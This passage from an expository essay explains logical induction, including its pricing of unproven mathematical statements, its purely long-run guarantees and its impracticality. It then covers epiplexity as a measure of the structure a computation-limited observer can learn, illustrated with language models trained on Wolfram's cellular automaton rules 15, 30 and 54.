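Some patterns give only a probability. Suppose a market prices the statement "this digit of π is a 7" for a series of digits too far out to calculate on the day they are priced. If a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient trader can tell which, the prices approach 10 cents. If the market kept the price at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share, wait until someone calculated the digit, and then sell a share on another digit, gaining an average of 5 cents per share. Once the list of theorems settles whether a particular digit is a 7, the price of that statement moves towards $1 or zero. Nobody has proved that the digits of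 π are this unpredictable.

Reasonable prices can still look badly calibrated. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a distant digit of π determines whether each group is all true or all false. If nobody can predict the digits, 50 cents is the right price for each statement. But after a group of a billion true statements, the reasoner will have given even odds to more than a billion statements, nearly all of them true.

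### The long wait

The guarantees of logical induction apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the sequence would still meet the criterion, because mistakes on a finite number of days can't give a trader unlimited profits. The criterion therefore doesn't rule out terrible beliefs on any particular day, including the day the reasoner has to make a decision.

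The algorithm is also too slow to use. A program can find suitable prices by trying one combination after another, but ten statements priced to the nearest cent already have about 10²⁰ combinations. The algorithm also doesn't select which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

It also must remain unsure of some claims that seem well supported. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable in the theory, its final price would be less than $1, even though the price of every particular case would approach $1. Ideally, a reasoner would become certain of the general claim after confirming enough cases, but no computable method can do this if its final beliefs are consistent.

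A reader of the MIRI essay raised a more general objection. The logical inductor combines all efficient strategies, but it is slower than any of them, so a reasoner that can run only efficient strategies can't use it. The reader raised the same objection to Solomonoff induction, which combines all computable predictors but is not itself computable. A skilled chess player's moves may resemble those we would get by consulting every chess player and weighting their advice by past success. But the player consults nobody else, so the resemblance doesn't show that the player approximates this procedure.

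The objection is a good reason not to treat the algorithm as a design for a practical reasoner, but it is less damaging to what the theorems establish. Updating on proofs by Bayes' rule could make probabilities swing endlessly. The algorithm is an example of a computable method that avoids these swings while also learning from patterns in mathematics, and it wasn't obvious that such a method could exist.

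### Prices for a simulation that nobody can finish

The theorems apply to physics because what a deterministic theory predicts from a fixed initial state is a mathematical fact. Suppose a program contains a planet's laws and starting conditions and calculates its weather on day n, but takes far too long to run. A logical inductor could still assign probabilities to statements about the program's output.

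| What is true of the simulated planet | What happens to the prices |
|---|---|
| Its total energy never changes | The price of "the energy on day n equals the starting energy" approaches $1 |
| Every day is either dry, rainy or snowy | The three prices for day n come to add up to about $1 |
| A certain pressure pattern always brings rain | The price of rain comes to be at least as high as the price of the pattern |
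| It rains on 30% of days, and no efficient method can tell which | The price of rain approaches 30 cents |

Meteorologists have these kinds of beliefs about the real weather. Here the reasoner would have them about a program whose code it knows completely.

However, traders can enforce these prices only if the simulation eventually finishes and settles their bets. The proofs allow for this by letting the market run forever. A physical reasoner could check short simulations, but some longer ones would outlast the universe, so it would have to trust that the patterns in the short ones continue.

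Garrabrant and colleagues also define expected values for numbers that the reasoner hasn't calculated yet, so the physicist with the missing probability could use one in place of b. If that value is 0.2, the weight of theory A rises to 0.78. If the computation finishes a year later and shows that b is 0.9, the weight falls to 0.44, even though the detector has recorded nothing new.

Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before general relativity, but it became strong evidence for Einstein's theory only once he showed that the theory explained it. A perfect Bayesian would have given the theory credit from the start. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe the status of their own answer as unclear.

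### How much can a limited observer learn?

Logical induction concerns what to believe about statements that we can't yet check. A more recent line of work measures how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, consider every program P that can calculate the probability of the data X, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. They choose the program that minimizes

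|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss. This resembles the sum that Hutter used to compare theories involving chance, but with a time limit. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

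A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives every outcome a probability of one half. Their time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. A million bits from a strong pseudorandom generator have about the same epiplexity and time-bounded entropy for an efficient observer.

Observers with limited computation may even have to break Bayes' rule. Suppose a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, turns each string of n bits into a different string of n bits. An observer who sees a random input first can predict the output perfectly. By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the output first should be able to predict the input perfectly, because both orders must give the pair the same total probability. No efficient observer can do this, because it would have to invert the function. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if such functions exist,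 an efficient model that predicts a function's outputs well from its inputs can't satisfy Bayes' rule.

### Three rules and a shortcut

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on the rows of black and white cells that Wolfram studied. They trained language models to take a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. To estimate epiplexity, they added up the gap between the model's loss during training and its final loss. For example, if the gap averaged 0.1 bits per symbol over a billion symbols, the estimate would be 100 million bits. This method isn't rigorous, so they also used a slower one that gives an explicit code for the trained model. Its estimates were usually several times smaller, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order.

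| Rule | How training went | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model improved slowly throughout | High | Medium |

The three rules are almost equally short, so we can infer little from a law's length about how much a limited observer can learn from its consequences.

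Uncertainty about the initial state makes prediction even harder. In another experiment, the models had to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. Their loss eventually fell to h bits, the best possible, but the computation needed to get there grew exponentially with h. We would expect this if the models were in effect trying all 2ʰ possible starting rows and discarding those that didn't fit, a search that isn't needed to generate the data.

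Another experiment with rule 54 compared two models that predicted many steps ahead. The first predicted the final row directly, while the second could write out the rows in between. With little computing power, the first model did better, and its epiplexity at first rose with more computation. Finzi and colleagues think it was learning about gliders, small patterns that move along the row, and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the second model suddenly became better and its epiplexity fell sharply. It had probably learned to apply the rule one step at a time, which takes a much shorter program.

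Before that point, the limited observer's best theory was longer than the true law. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the same holds for the natural world. They estimate that text has more epiplexity than images, and that over 99% of the information in one image collection was unpredictable detail. Much shorter programs might describe all such data by simulating basic physics, but they would probably need more computation than any physical observer could perform.

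These results come from particular neural networks, and a better training method might find shorter programs. Theory can't yet rule this out. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data has epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. For a million bits of data, that guarantees only about 20 bits of structure, ignoring constants. High epiplexity also doesn't ensure that what a model learns will be useful for any particular task.

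The definition helps show when knowing the laws is useful. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), applying the idea to markets, points out that a learner can find a great deal of structure in the output of a crisis simulator, but that there can be far less left to find once the learner has the simulator's code. This happens only if the learner can use the code within its time limit. An observer that can run rule 54 for all the required steps would need little more than the rule, while a slower observer with the same rule would still have to learn about gliders.
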